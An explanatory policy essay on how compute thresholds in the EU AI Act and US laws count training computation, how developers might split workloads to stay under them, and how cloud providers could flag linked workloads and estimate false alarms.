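# Telling ordinary AI engineering from deliberate evasion of compute rules

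## Compute rules and the problem of innocent splitting

A compute rule is a law or treaty term whose duties depend on how much computation a developer used to train an AI model. Above a set threshold, the developer must notify an authority, test the model for dangerous abilities or meet other conditions. But the computation behind a model is usually split up. For reasons of cost and engineering, developers stop and restart training, update finished models, divide work between data centres and build new models out of old ones. A developer could do the same things to stay under a threshold. Anyone who writes a compute rule, or judges a suspicious case under one, needs a way to tell ordinary engineering from evasion.

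### Measuring training computation

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform in enormous numbers. A law article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. Chip speed, measured in operations per second, is a different quantity with a similar abbreviation, FLOP/s.

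A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, the fragments of words into which developers cut text. For each token the chips first compute the model's prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. They then work out how every parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training computation is therefore roughly

C = 6 × N × D

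where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, apply the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. They arrive at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. A fuller calculation, with the extra cost of processing long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the short formula is only about 6% off. Some models use only a part of their parameters for each token, and for those N is the number in use.

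A second way to calculate the total is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of training, and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved (usually 20 to 60%). Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak near 10^15 operations per second. At an assumed 40% of peak, those chips would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This method matters for enforcement because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, while parameter and token counts are often trade secrets.

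The two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average in a comparison of 23 estimates that Erben and colleagues report. A model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP by one method may come out at 1.1 × 10^25 by the other, above a 10^25 threshold, even though nobody has split or hidden anything.

### Why computation stands in for capability

Legislators want to identify the most capable models early, but a model can't be tested before it exists. A developer can, however, estimate training computation beforehand, and outsiders can check it afterwards. Computation at the frontier also costs so much that a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies.

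Compute is linked to capability through scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make smaller prediction errors as their training compute grows. Particular abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in the models OpenAI trained while developing GPT-3, where performance stayed near zero in the smaller models and then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

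The proxy has been getting weaker. According to research cited in the same article, better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling the computation budget every nine months. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in a model that spends more computation on each answer. He concludes that thresholds are useful as a pre-screen but not sufficient, and the law article likewise treats them as a filter that should lead to closer scrutiny. A developer that falls below the threshold because its methods are efficient has therefore not evaded the rule. The rule has missed a capable model and needs to be improved.

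### The thresholds now in force

The most important compute rule in force is in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model matches or exceeds the most advanced models if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it.

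The Commission has discretion on both sides of the threshold. A provider above 10^25 may argue that its model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 based on its capabilities, so a provider that kept its total just under the threshold would escape the presumption but could still end up with the same duties.

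The Commission has to adjust the threshold when technology requires it, but has so far left it unchanged. Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10^26, because the present figure covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. Ansari, writing in September 2026, still lists 10^25 as the figure in force. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

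The Commission has only been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent the first binding requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

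American rules set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models above that threshold until President Trump revoked the order. California's governor vetoed a first state bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047. California's later law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use the 10^26 figure. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is well above the European threshold and well below the American one.

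States could write the same quantity into a treaty. Each party would then want assurance about data centres on the other's territory. Secure chips might provide this by measuring their own workloads and reporting a verdict, perhaps only a yes or no, while keeping code and data private. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite an estimate by Heim and colleagues that chipmakers would need two to four years to build in the technology to certify such details of a workload. An inspector could not tell from a yes or no alone why a developer had arranged its work in a particular way.

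### What turns splitting into structuring

Seferis and Fist borrow the word "structuring" from finance, where people break a large payment into small ones to stay under a reporting limit. By their definition, AI developers do this when they "split or modify compute workloads for the purpose of avoiding regulation". A workload is one job as the operator of the computers sees it, and a training run is all the workloads that together produce one set of model weights. A developer might train in stages under different cloud accounts, carrying the partly trained weights from one to the next. It might run parts of the training in parallel with several providers and have the parts exchange updates. It might also disguise the work as something else, such as a weather simulation.

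Suppose two companies each train a model in four workloads of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. Every workload after the first starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the state of training. One company changed providers three times because its leases ran out. The other changed providers so that nobody's records would show a workload above 10^25. The chips, the hours and the amounts of data transferred could be identical. Only the second company has engaged in structuring, because structuring means splitting the work "for the purpose of" avoiding detection.

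That phrase causes difficulty because cloud companies don't measure purpose. The detection method that Seferis and Fist propose uses quantities such as total operations, speed and traffic between machines. It labels a suspicious customer "to-be-inspected", meaning that somebody should take a closer look. Both companies in the example would receive this label.

Purpose is also irrelevant to part of the problem. Both companies used more than 10^25 FLOP on one model, and the European rule refers to the cumulative amount, so both owed the Commission a notification whatever their reasons for stopping. If the company with the expired leases sent one, it has done nothing wrong. If it forgot, it has broken the rule without structuring. It therefore helps to keep three questions apart:

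- Does this computation count towards the threshold?
- Did the developer declare it?
- Did the developer split the work in order to avoid the rule?

Whether computation counts depends on the aggregation rule, the part of a compute rule that determines which workloads to add together. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition creates an incentive to design training methods that satisfy its wording but defeat its aim. A developer may then split its work on purpose and still have no obligations under the rule as written, which makes the case much harder than one of plain concealment.

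Erben and colleagues distinguish between checking the amount of compute a developer has reported and finding a run it never reported. An authority can check a reported amount by comparing the parameter estimate with the hardware estimate. Finding an unreported run requires other sources, such as cloud companies' records, a register of large computing clusters, or employees who come forward.

Purpose takes the most work to establish because it requires evidence about people and their decisions, so it makes sense to leave it until the other two questions are answered. An authority that finds the computation did not count, or that the developer declared all of it, will often not need to investigate purpose.

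Four ordinary practices cause most of the difficulty. Developers interrupt long training runs and resume them from checkpoints, because machines fail and leases on them end. They fine-tune finished models, which means training them further with much less computation than the original training used, and release the results as a series of updates. They spread training over several sites when no single site has enough power or chips, or when the data cannot leave where it is stored. They also reuse earlier models to save money, either by merging the weights of several into one or by distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older one.

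### Two ways to be wrong

An authority judging such cases can wrongly accuse an honest developer or miss a dishonest one. Seferis and Fist would rather it carry out an unneeded inspection than miss a training run that breaks the rules. They argue that future models may pose severe risks, and that false alarms (flags on work that broke no rule) are tolerable because only a handful of companies can pay for frontier training.

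The argument about risk has force, but the argument about numbers is weaker. Splitting makes large runs look small, so a screen for split runs has to start far below the legal threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest looking at single workloads of 10^24 FLOP or more. With the same hundredfold margin, a screen for the European threshold would start at 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines start to regard models as general-purpose at that level, which the Commission describes as typical for models with one billion parameters. Far more than a handful of companies train models of that size.

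The developer bears most of the burden of a false alarm. It has to answer questions while its release may be waiting, and to clear itself it may have to disclose its model's architecture and the size of its training data, which developers guard closely. A false alarm can also affect cloud companies' customers. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that American authorities may be conducting an unconstitutional search when they compel access to users' data through a cloud provider, particularly if the users have encrypted it.

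A missed run exposes the public to a model whose developer skipped the evaluation and security duties. Competitors who obeyed the rule have also paid for work that the evader avoided. These losses are harder to see than the harm from a false accusation, because a wrongly accused developer knows what happened and can complain, while the people affected by an undeclared model may never learn that there was anything to declare. An authority that hears only complaints about false alarms could easily become too lenient.

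The right balance also depends on the consequences of the decision. An unneeded inspection is a nuisance, and a regulator may reasonably accept a fair number of them to catch one concealed run. A fine for deliberate evasion does much more damage to an innocent developer, and Seferis and Fist's argument for generous flagging does not justify such a fine.

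## Choosing which computation is added together

A limit of 10^25 FLOP is ambiguous unless the rule also states which computation to add together. A legislator can apply the limit to each workload, to everything one customer runs, to everything a group of chips performs, or to all the training that led to one set of weights. The same developer can be well below the limit by one of these measures and above it by another.

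### Four ways to add up computation

Counting per workload is the easiest method, because the operator of the computers already has a record of each job and doesn't need to know what the customer did before or elsewhere. But it misses any run split into workloads below the limit, whatever the reason for the split. Both companies in the earlier example would escape, because each of their workloads was below 10^25. The method can also flag jobs that don't train a large model, such as a big scientific simulation or a job that trains many small models side by side to compare settings.

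A cloud company can instead count computation per customer, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of cloud companies in AI regulation, calls "compute accounting". The company estimates how much computation a customer has used on a cluster across one or more workloads. It doesn't have to know what the workloads were, because none of them can be larger than the customer's total. A customer with a total of 10^24 FLOP can't have trained a 10^25 FLOP model there. Few customers have access to enough chips for a frontier model, so the company can rule out most of them immediately.

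An upper bound on a customer's computation can show that the customer stayed under a limit, but not that it exceeded one. A company that trains twelve unrelated models of 10^24 FLOP in a year has a total of 1.2 × 10^25, but has no obligations under a rule that applies to individual models. The same is true of a company that uses most of its chips to answer users' questions. The count also needs a time period, since any customer who stays long enough will eventually pass any limit. And it will be too low for a developer who rents from several cloud companies, opens accounts through subsidiaries or owns some of its hardware, unless somebody combines the totals.

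An advantage of counting computation per cluster (a group of chips wired together to work as one machine) is that inspectors can find and visit the chips. But today's clusters are so large that the count measures little more than capacity. Erben and colleagues note that xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100 chips in July 2024. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster that size performs 10^25 operations in about three days, whatever it is running. Every tenant of a large shared data centre would therefore come under suspicion. A developer that split its training between two sites would also show only part of its computation at each.

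The remaining option is to count by lineage, the chain of earlier models and training stages from which a model's weights descend. A lineage count adds up the computation of every stage in the chain. *GLiDE* (2026) documents an ordinary example, in which developers turned Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B into a model that chooses among up to 255 options. They first trained the base model to reason and then converted it to make these choices. Next, they ran five short rounds of training, averaging the new weights with the previous ones after each round. Finally, they trained twice from the same checkpoint with different random seeds, producing two final models. They describe this work as a "directed checkpoint lineage" and not as independent training runs, although an operator might see nine separate workloads. A lineage count for either final model leaves out the last run of the other, because neither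 model's weights descend from the other's.

Lineages cross company boundaries, so counting by lineage can catch firms that did little of the training. If a small firm modifies a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, using 2 × 10^23 of its own, the lineage total passes 10^25 even though the firm did only 2% of the computation. The European Commission therefore treats such a firm as a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. A lineage count can also miss a capable model, because a distilled student doesn't inherit its teacher's weights.

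A rule about models should still count computation by lineage, because only that count measures how much computation went into a model. The other three counts work better as screens, since outsiders can apply them without the developer's help.

### What updates the final weights

Erben and colleagues turn the idea of a lineage into rules. By default, they count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final deployed model. A developer may leave out a technique only if it meets clear criteria. They prefer this to a list of named techniques because legislators can't predict how developers will train future models, and a list would need constant revision.

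In doubtful cases, they count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program that learned by playing against itself, shows why Erben and colleagues need the question about inputs. For each move, the program used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search through possible continuations of the game. Training on the resulting move took only about 10^11 FLOP, so a count limited to weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues count the search because the positions from these games were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them. They would leave out the computation used to generate data that other developers could reuse for other models.

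Erben and colleagues also exclude discarded branches from a model's total computation. Engineers often run experiments to test an idea or to check how a design behaves as it grows, then abandon the resulting weights. Erben and colleagues regard this work as a contribution to the field's general progress, comparable to the insights from earlier research that go into every new model. The computation behind published research is not added to the total of a model that draws on it.

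The exclusion also has a practical reason. An experiment may inform five later models, and an authority would have to divide the experiment's computation among them or count it five times. A developer that tested its ideas thoroughly would also appear to have built a more powerful model than a rival that guessed correctly the first time.

Developers may later reuse a branch they discarded, which is the weakness of the exclusion. If engineers abandon a checkpoint in March and average its weights into the main model in June, the computation used to train it becomes part of the lineage. Developers therefore have to keep records of their failed experiments, even though those experiments don't count unless they are reused.

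### Two estimates and a margin for small operations

The second rule concerns measurement. Developers must report both of the estimates described earlier, the hardware-based and the parameter-based one. The authority then compares the geometric mean of the two with the threshold. For estimates A and B, this is

G = √(A × B)

The methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a factor of about 2.1 is only one standard deviation above the average. When two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the compromise, their geometric mean, is about 18% above the lower estimate, and the higher estimate is about 18% above the mean. An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which is slightly lower whenever the estimates differ. A legislator who adopted the rule would have to choose between the two means.

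Averaging makes sense if both methods measure the same work and differ because of rough assumptions, for example about how busy the chips were, but it makes less sense if they measure different work. A hardware meter registers everything that runs on the chips, including experiments that the first rule excludes. Erben and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an authority can use the hardware figure as a ceiling when checking the other estimate. But if the developer averages the two figures, the result includes part of the excluded computation.

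The developer should therefore subtract excluded work from the hardware figure before averaging. This is easy if an abandoned branch ran as a separate job, but much harder if several processes shared the same chips, because current tools can't measure how much each process used.

Under the third rule, developers may leave minor operations out of detailed tracking if these together make up less than 20% of total training computation and the developer certifies this. The authority can still demand a full count of a technique it considers risky. Erben and colleagues got 20% by rounding up the 18% difference that remains after averaging. They consider anything smaller to be within measurement error.

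The authority needs its power to demand a full count because small operations can have large effects. A late stage of training taught Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, to prefer better answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or one part in 80,000 of the original training. They warn that such techniques can significantly improve particular abilities. Developers may also use much more computation in late stages. DeepSeek used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model on training after the initial phase, mainly to improve reasoning, which is right at the limit of the allowance.

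The allowance for minor operations can determine whether a model near the threshold falls above or below it. A developer with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could classify 2.3 × 10^24 as minor operations and report 9.7 × 10^24, which is below a threshold of 10^25. Erben and colleagues accept errors of this size because compute thresholds distinguish between models that differ by factors of ten. That is reasonable for sorting models into broad classes, but a legal duty starts at an exact number. A legislator could avoid the problem by letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations but requiring them to add a rough estimate for the whole group.

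### How the Commission counts

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out the method for counting computation that providers in Europe have to work with. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Commission starts from a broader principle than Erben and colleagues. It says providers should generally count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This covers parameter updates and the generation of synthetic data that the provider keeps private, including samples it discards.

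The two approaches reach the same result on failed experiments. The Commission excludes computation that improved the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. This is a better test than whether the developer discarded a branch, because it depends on what passed from the experiment to the final model. The computation counts if the engineers took weights from the experiment, but not if they took only knowledge.

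The Commission also leaves out model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that accounting standards should reduce opportunities for gaming without discouraging responsible risk mitigation. Exempting tests serves that aim, since a developer close to the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less. Exempting safety training would be riskier. Erben and colleagues advise against it because such training often improves capabilities too, and is hard to distinguish from capability training.

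Another exclusion is recomputing activations. To save memory, chips can delete these intermediate results and calculate them again when needed. The repeated calculation adds nothing to the model, but a meter that counts every operation would include it.

The Commission is less demanding about measurement. A provider may use either method, or another one, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure and documents its assumptions. It doesn't have to average two estimates, which saves work. But the authority loses an automatic cross-check, and a provider close to the threshold can choose whichever defensible method gives the lower number.

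The Commission is stricter about time. It treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run through all the provider's later development, before and after release, so giving an update a new name doesn't reset the count. Providers must estimate the total computation before the pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they still have to monitor actual and expected computation throughout the model's life.

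### A worked count

Suppose a developer limited to 10^25 FLOP does the following work on one cluster. The repeated steps are ones the developer had to redo after crashes.

| Work | FLOP | In the lineage total | On the hardware meter |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.5 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Abandoned branch | 2.0 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| Steps repeated after crashes | 0.3 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
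| Total counted | | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.18 × 10^25 |

Every item is below the limit, so a count per workload raises no concern. A count per customer or per cluster gives 1.18 × 10^25, which is above the limit. The lineage total is 9.5 × 10^24, just below the limit. It leaves out the abandoned branch, which contributed no weights, and the lost attempt at the repeated steps, because each step enters the final model only once.

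If the developer uses the lineage total as its parameter-based estimate and the raw meter reading as its hardware-based estimate, the geometric mean is √(9.5 × 11.8) × 10^24, or about 1.06 × 10^25. This puts the developer over the limit because of a branch that the first rule excludes. The harmonic mean, 1.05 × 10^25, is also over the limit. But if the developer first subtracts the branch from the meter reading, the hardware figure falls to 9.8 × 10^24 and the geometric mean to about 9.65 × 10^24, which is under the limit. The subtraction therefore affects the outcome far more than the choice of average does.

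Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer could report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and would not yet have to notify the Commission. Another 5 × 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning, half as much as it has already done, would bring the total to the limit. If the developer averaged the weights of the abandoned branch into the model, the total would rise to 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP and it would have to notify the Commission.

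An authority that saw only the meter reading would have good reason to question the developer. The developer could answer with the log of the abandoned branch and evidence that none of its weights or data reached the final model. Neither side would need to discuss why the developer had divided the work this way.

### Whether a good rule makes purpose irrelevant

The example supports the claim that nobody has to investigate a company's purpose if the aggregation rule is good enough. Under a lineage rule, the two companies in the earlier example have the same duty, so the honest one doesn't have to defend its motives and the other gains no exemption by splitting.

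The Commission has taken a similar approach in another part of the AI Act, which regulates high-risk uses such as recruitment and law enforcement. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of draft guidelines from 2026, the Commission would treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It would assess split architectures as a whole to prevent circumvention. The classification depends on what the combined system is for, not on why the provider split it.

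But a lineage rule only works if the authority knows which workloads belong together. The developer knows this, but a cloud company that sees one job in each of four accounts may not. Researchers have begun to develop tests that detect family relationships from model weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports that, in a test on small image models, altered copies of a model scored at least 0.695, while unrelated models scored at most 0.004. In small language models, the test also detected descendants after fine-tuning and compression. It did not detect distilled students, which scored about 0.002 even though they matched their teacher's top prediction 79% of the time.

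The signal also weakens with repeated fine-tuning. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), a different test gave lower similarity scores with each round, although the relationship remained detectable over several generations. These experiments used models far smaller than those near a legal threshold. Even a reliable test would show only that two models are related, and only if the authority had both. It would not show how much computation was used to derive one from the other, or identify an ancestor that the developer had kept secret.

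The other difficulty, which Erben and colleagues warned about, is that developers can design their work around the wording of a rule. Their own proposals have this weakness. When a developer builds a new model out of several finished ones, they would by default count only the computation of the largest, and they acknowledge that a developer might hide computation by adding many slightly smaller models. Developers also have a reason to classify computation as minor, because of the 20% allowance, and to call a useful run an experiment, because discarded branches are excluded.

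Legislators can close such gaps as they find them, but frequent changes can disrupt providers' plans. Erben and colleagues describe a provider that plans its training around a technique outside the current definition. If the definition changes before release, the provider may have to reconsider whether to deploy the model, even though its plan was lawful when made. The same could happen to a developer that never intended to evade the rules.

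The claim therefore holds for the duty to notify, provided that the records are complete. An authority can calculate the total and tell the developer whether it must notify. Purpose matters again if the developer concealed the link between its workloads, because an innocent omission and a deliberate one deserve different penalties. It also matters if the developer disclosed everything but arranged the work to fall outside the definition, although proof of intent cannot by itself create a duty that the rule doesn't contain. The legislator would need a separate provision against avoidance, or a power like the Commission's to designate a model because of its capabilities.

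## Flagging linked workloads and estimating false alarms

An outsider who wants to link workloads has to rely on records that cloud companies keep for other purposes, mainly billing and keeping their machines running.

### What a provider can see without reading code

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so they know what hardware each customer reserved and for how long. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a provider can convert these chip-hours into total operations. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. At 40% of peak speed, the chips perform about 10^24 operations. The provider has to assume the 40% figure unless it measures how busy the chips were.

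Providers also monitor network traffic between machines, data entering and leaving the cluster, and energy use. Some record how heavily the customer uses each chip's cores and memory. Customer accounts also include a name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses and access times.

Providers don't collect the customer's code, training data or settings. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, they can still estimate what type of work a customer is doing and how much computation it takes, but they can't check what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The constitutional objection Lu raises to searches of cloud customers' data may be weaker for usage metrics, because under the American third-party doctrine people lose some protection for information they hand to a company.

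Providers can't see the most useful fact for a lineage count, which is whether a job started from an earlier job's checkpoint. A provider may notice that a job loaded a terabyte of data when it started, but it can't tell whether that was a data set or a checkpoint that would link the two jobs.

Researchers have suggested further signals for identifying the type of work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a game-theoretic study by RAND, an American research institute, that proposes measuring how many of a chip's instructions are multiply-accumulate operations, the basic step in neural networks. The RAND study also recommends pairing this with identity checks, which work whatever the size of the job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns against treating high numerical precision as a sign that a chip is training a model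 rather than running a finished one, because developers have trained large models at low precision too. Watching for repeated changes to the weights in memory looks more promising, since only training requires them, but the report estimates that this method could take up to three years to develop.

### Sorting individual workloads

Seferis and Fist describe two algorithms that use the provider's records. The first classifies individual workloads. If the customer declares that a workload is training, the algorithm accepts the declaration. Otherwise, it compares the workload with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the rate at which machines in the cluster exchange data.

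| Result of the comparison | Label |
|---|---|
| The workload reaches all three limits | Training |
| It reaches one or two | Potentially training |
| It reaches none | Non-training |

The limit on total operations is 10^24 FLOP, the screening level for a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer would have to split a run at the threshold into more than a hundred pieces for every piece to fall below this limit, and the limits on speed and data exchange would still apply. Those two limits are not lowered in the same way, because splitting a run into successive jobs reduces the operations in each job but not its speed.

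The middle label, "potentially training", requires only one large value, so it covers much more than training. The customer with 1,000 H100s would get this label even if they had spent the month answering users' questions with a finished model. Declaring the work as inference (running a finished model) would not change the label, because the algorithm takes a declaration into account only when the customer declares training.

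Seferis and Fist defend this breadth by pointing out that disguise can only add activity, since a developer that surrounds its training with fake traffic must still run the training operations. This is a good argument that the sorting step will miss few large runs, but it doesn't help estimate how many innocent workloads end up in the same group.

### Adding workloads together

The second algorithm examines one customer at a time. It takes all the customer's workloads that might be training and goes through every time interval between the start of the earliest and the end of the latest. Within each interval it does the following:

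1. It adds up workloads that ran one after another.
2. It adds up workloads that ran side by side, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
3. It combines the two groups, so that a run split both ways still appears as one total.

If any total reaches the legal threshold, or any average speed reaches the speed limit, the algorithm returns "to-be-inspected". Otherwise it returns "benign".

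The algorithm adds parallel jobs together only if data passed between them, which is some evidence of a link, but it adds successive jobs without requiring any evidence. A company that trains one model in spring and an unrelated one in autumn gets the same total as a company that carried its weights from the first job to the second. An expired lease or a model update therefore looks like a split run.

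The speed limit causes even more false alarms. Seferis and Fist want it low enough that training a frontier model without exceeding it would take at least three or four years. Performing 10^26 FLOP over three years requires about 10^18 operations per second, which about 2,600 H100s can deliver at 40% of peak. A customer that kept 3,000 H100s busy for a week would use about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the legal threshold, but the algorithm would return "to-be-inspected" because of the speed alone. Under the European threshold, the same calculation gives a limit of about 260 chips.

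A speed limit is useful because it gives the authority a warning before the total has built up. But a provider could use it to decide whom to watch and apply the term "inspected" only to customers whose totals approach the threshold. Egan and Heim's scheme works roughly this way. As Ansari describes it, providers would track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the regulatory threshold.

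To set the data-exchange limit, Seferis and Fist multiply the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates during training, then reduce the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe. If the weights take up a terabyte and the developer updates them a million times, full synchronisation moves about 10^18 bytes. Dividing that by a thousand gives a limit of 10^15 bytes, or one petabyte. In the experiments they cite, which used small models on 32 chips, low-communication training cut traffic by a factor of about 500. A cut that large would still leave two petabytes, enough to trigger a flag. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if parallel groups could train a frontier model while exchanging almost nothing.

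Neither algorithm tests purpose, so "to-be-inspected" means only that a set of workloads could be one large run.

### The conditions the method depends on

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that these companies can record the measurements described above without invading customers' privacy, verify who their customers are, and report large workloads to each other or to a central body. They also assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, so forcing the developer to take three years or more is as effective as stopping it.

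The assumptions about identity and sharing are the weakest. The algorithm adds up the workloads of one customer, so it depends on someone recognising that two accounts belong to the same company. Seferis and Fist say that the reporting system is only partially implemented and that the main obstacle is political, since Europe, the United States and China would all have to cooperate. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) likewise says that data volumes and IP addresses might reveal a run divided between providers, but predicts that detection will be difficult unless the providers share information. It also says that work on identity checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly.

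Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that Chinese companies can legally rent computing power from American clouds or from clouds in third countries. Records of one company's work may therefore be spread across several jurisdictions, which makes them harder to share.

If identity checks fail, an authority could look for links between customers who appear to be strangers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends something close to this for treaties, where inspectors should assume that a single actor may be coordinating all of a cloud company's customers. That assumption is prudent when the suspected evader is a state, but it would be unworkable as a rule for ordinary commercial customers, because almost any group of companies together exceeds the threshold.

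Seferis and Fist present no experiments. They go through the ways a developer might split a run and argue that their method would catch each one if the assumptions hold. They don't report how often the method would flag an honest customer.

### Measured error rates for recognising training

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine basic readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use, from Nvidia chips once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier to recognise training. On ordinary, undisguised workloads, it recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. Moving the classifier's cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the researchers expect cloud companies to choose a setting that spares legitimate customers from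 false alarms.

Power meters offer a way to detect training without relying on the customer's software. In April 2026 Ansari could find no published false-alarm rate for this approach. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported one in October, although only from simulated data. Training alternates between heavy calculation and communication about once a second, and the paper's method tracks this rhythm in a building's power consumption, even as the rhythm drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings. Other work with a similar cycle also sets it off, because the method detects the cycle rather than training itself.

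All of these instruments detect whether a workload is training, but the authority needs to know whether separate workloads belong to one larger training run. If a developer trains ten small, unrelated models, a perfect classifier would correctly report all ten as training. The false alarm would come from then counting the ten as one run. The 3.06% false-alarm rate for recognising training therefore can't serve as the false-alarm rate for detecting structuring. Neither the classifier study nor the power-meter study includes a false-alarm rate for linking workloads.

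### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a method with low error rates can produce mostly false flags if what it looks for is rare. Suppose an authority screens 10,000 records, each covering one customer for a year, and ten of them involve structuring. The screen detects 95% of the records that involve structuring and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. On average, it produces 9.5 true flags and about 500 false ones (5% of 9,990), so fewer than 2% of the flags are correct.

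In general, if p is the share of structured cases, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The table applies this to a few combinations, all with a 95% detection rate. The inputs are illustrative because nobody knows how common structuring is or how well a full screening system would perform.

| Structured cases in 10,000 | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
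|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 5% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% |

Improving the detection rate barely increases the share of flags that are correct. If the screen in the top row caught all ten structured cases, that share would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to about half.

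A flag in the top row still raises the chance that a given customer was structuring from one in a thousand to about one in fifty-four. That justifies a letter with some questions, but not holding up a release or announcing an investigation, because an authority that did so would be wrong about 53 times for every time it was right. Seferis and Fist's preference for extra alarms is therefore reasonable only if the first step after a flag places little burden on the developer.

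The same arithmetic applies to published results. Rahman and Tajdari report that when their classifier labeled a recording as training, it was correct 97.4% of the time, but more than half of their recordings were of training. If only 1% of the recordings had been of training and the error rates were the same, about a quarter of those labels would be correct.

A second test can reduce false alarms. Applying one with the same error rates to the 509 flagged cases would leave about 9 structured and 25 honest ones, so roughly a quarter of the remaining flags would be right. This assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, but a company that changes cloud providers every few months for good reasons will look suspicious in both billing and traffic records. Its explanation for the moves is a different kind of evidence and is much more likely to distinguish it from an evader.

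For the same reason, false alarms won't fall evenly on honest developers. A screen with an average false alarm rate of 5% might almost never flag a company with one long lease, but might flag a company several times a year if it rents wherever chips are available. An authority should estimate the rate separately for each common way of working.

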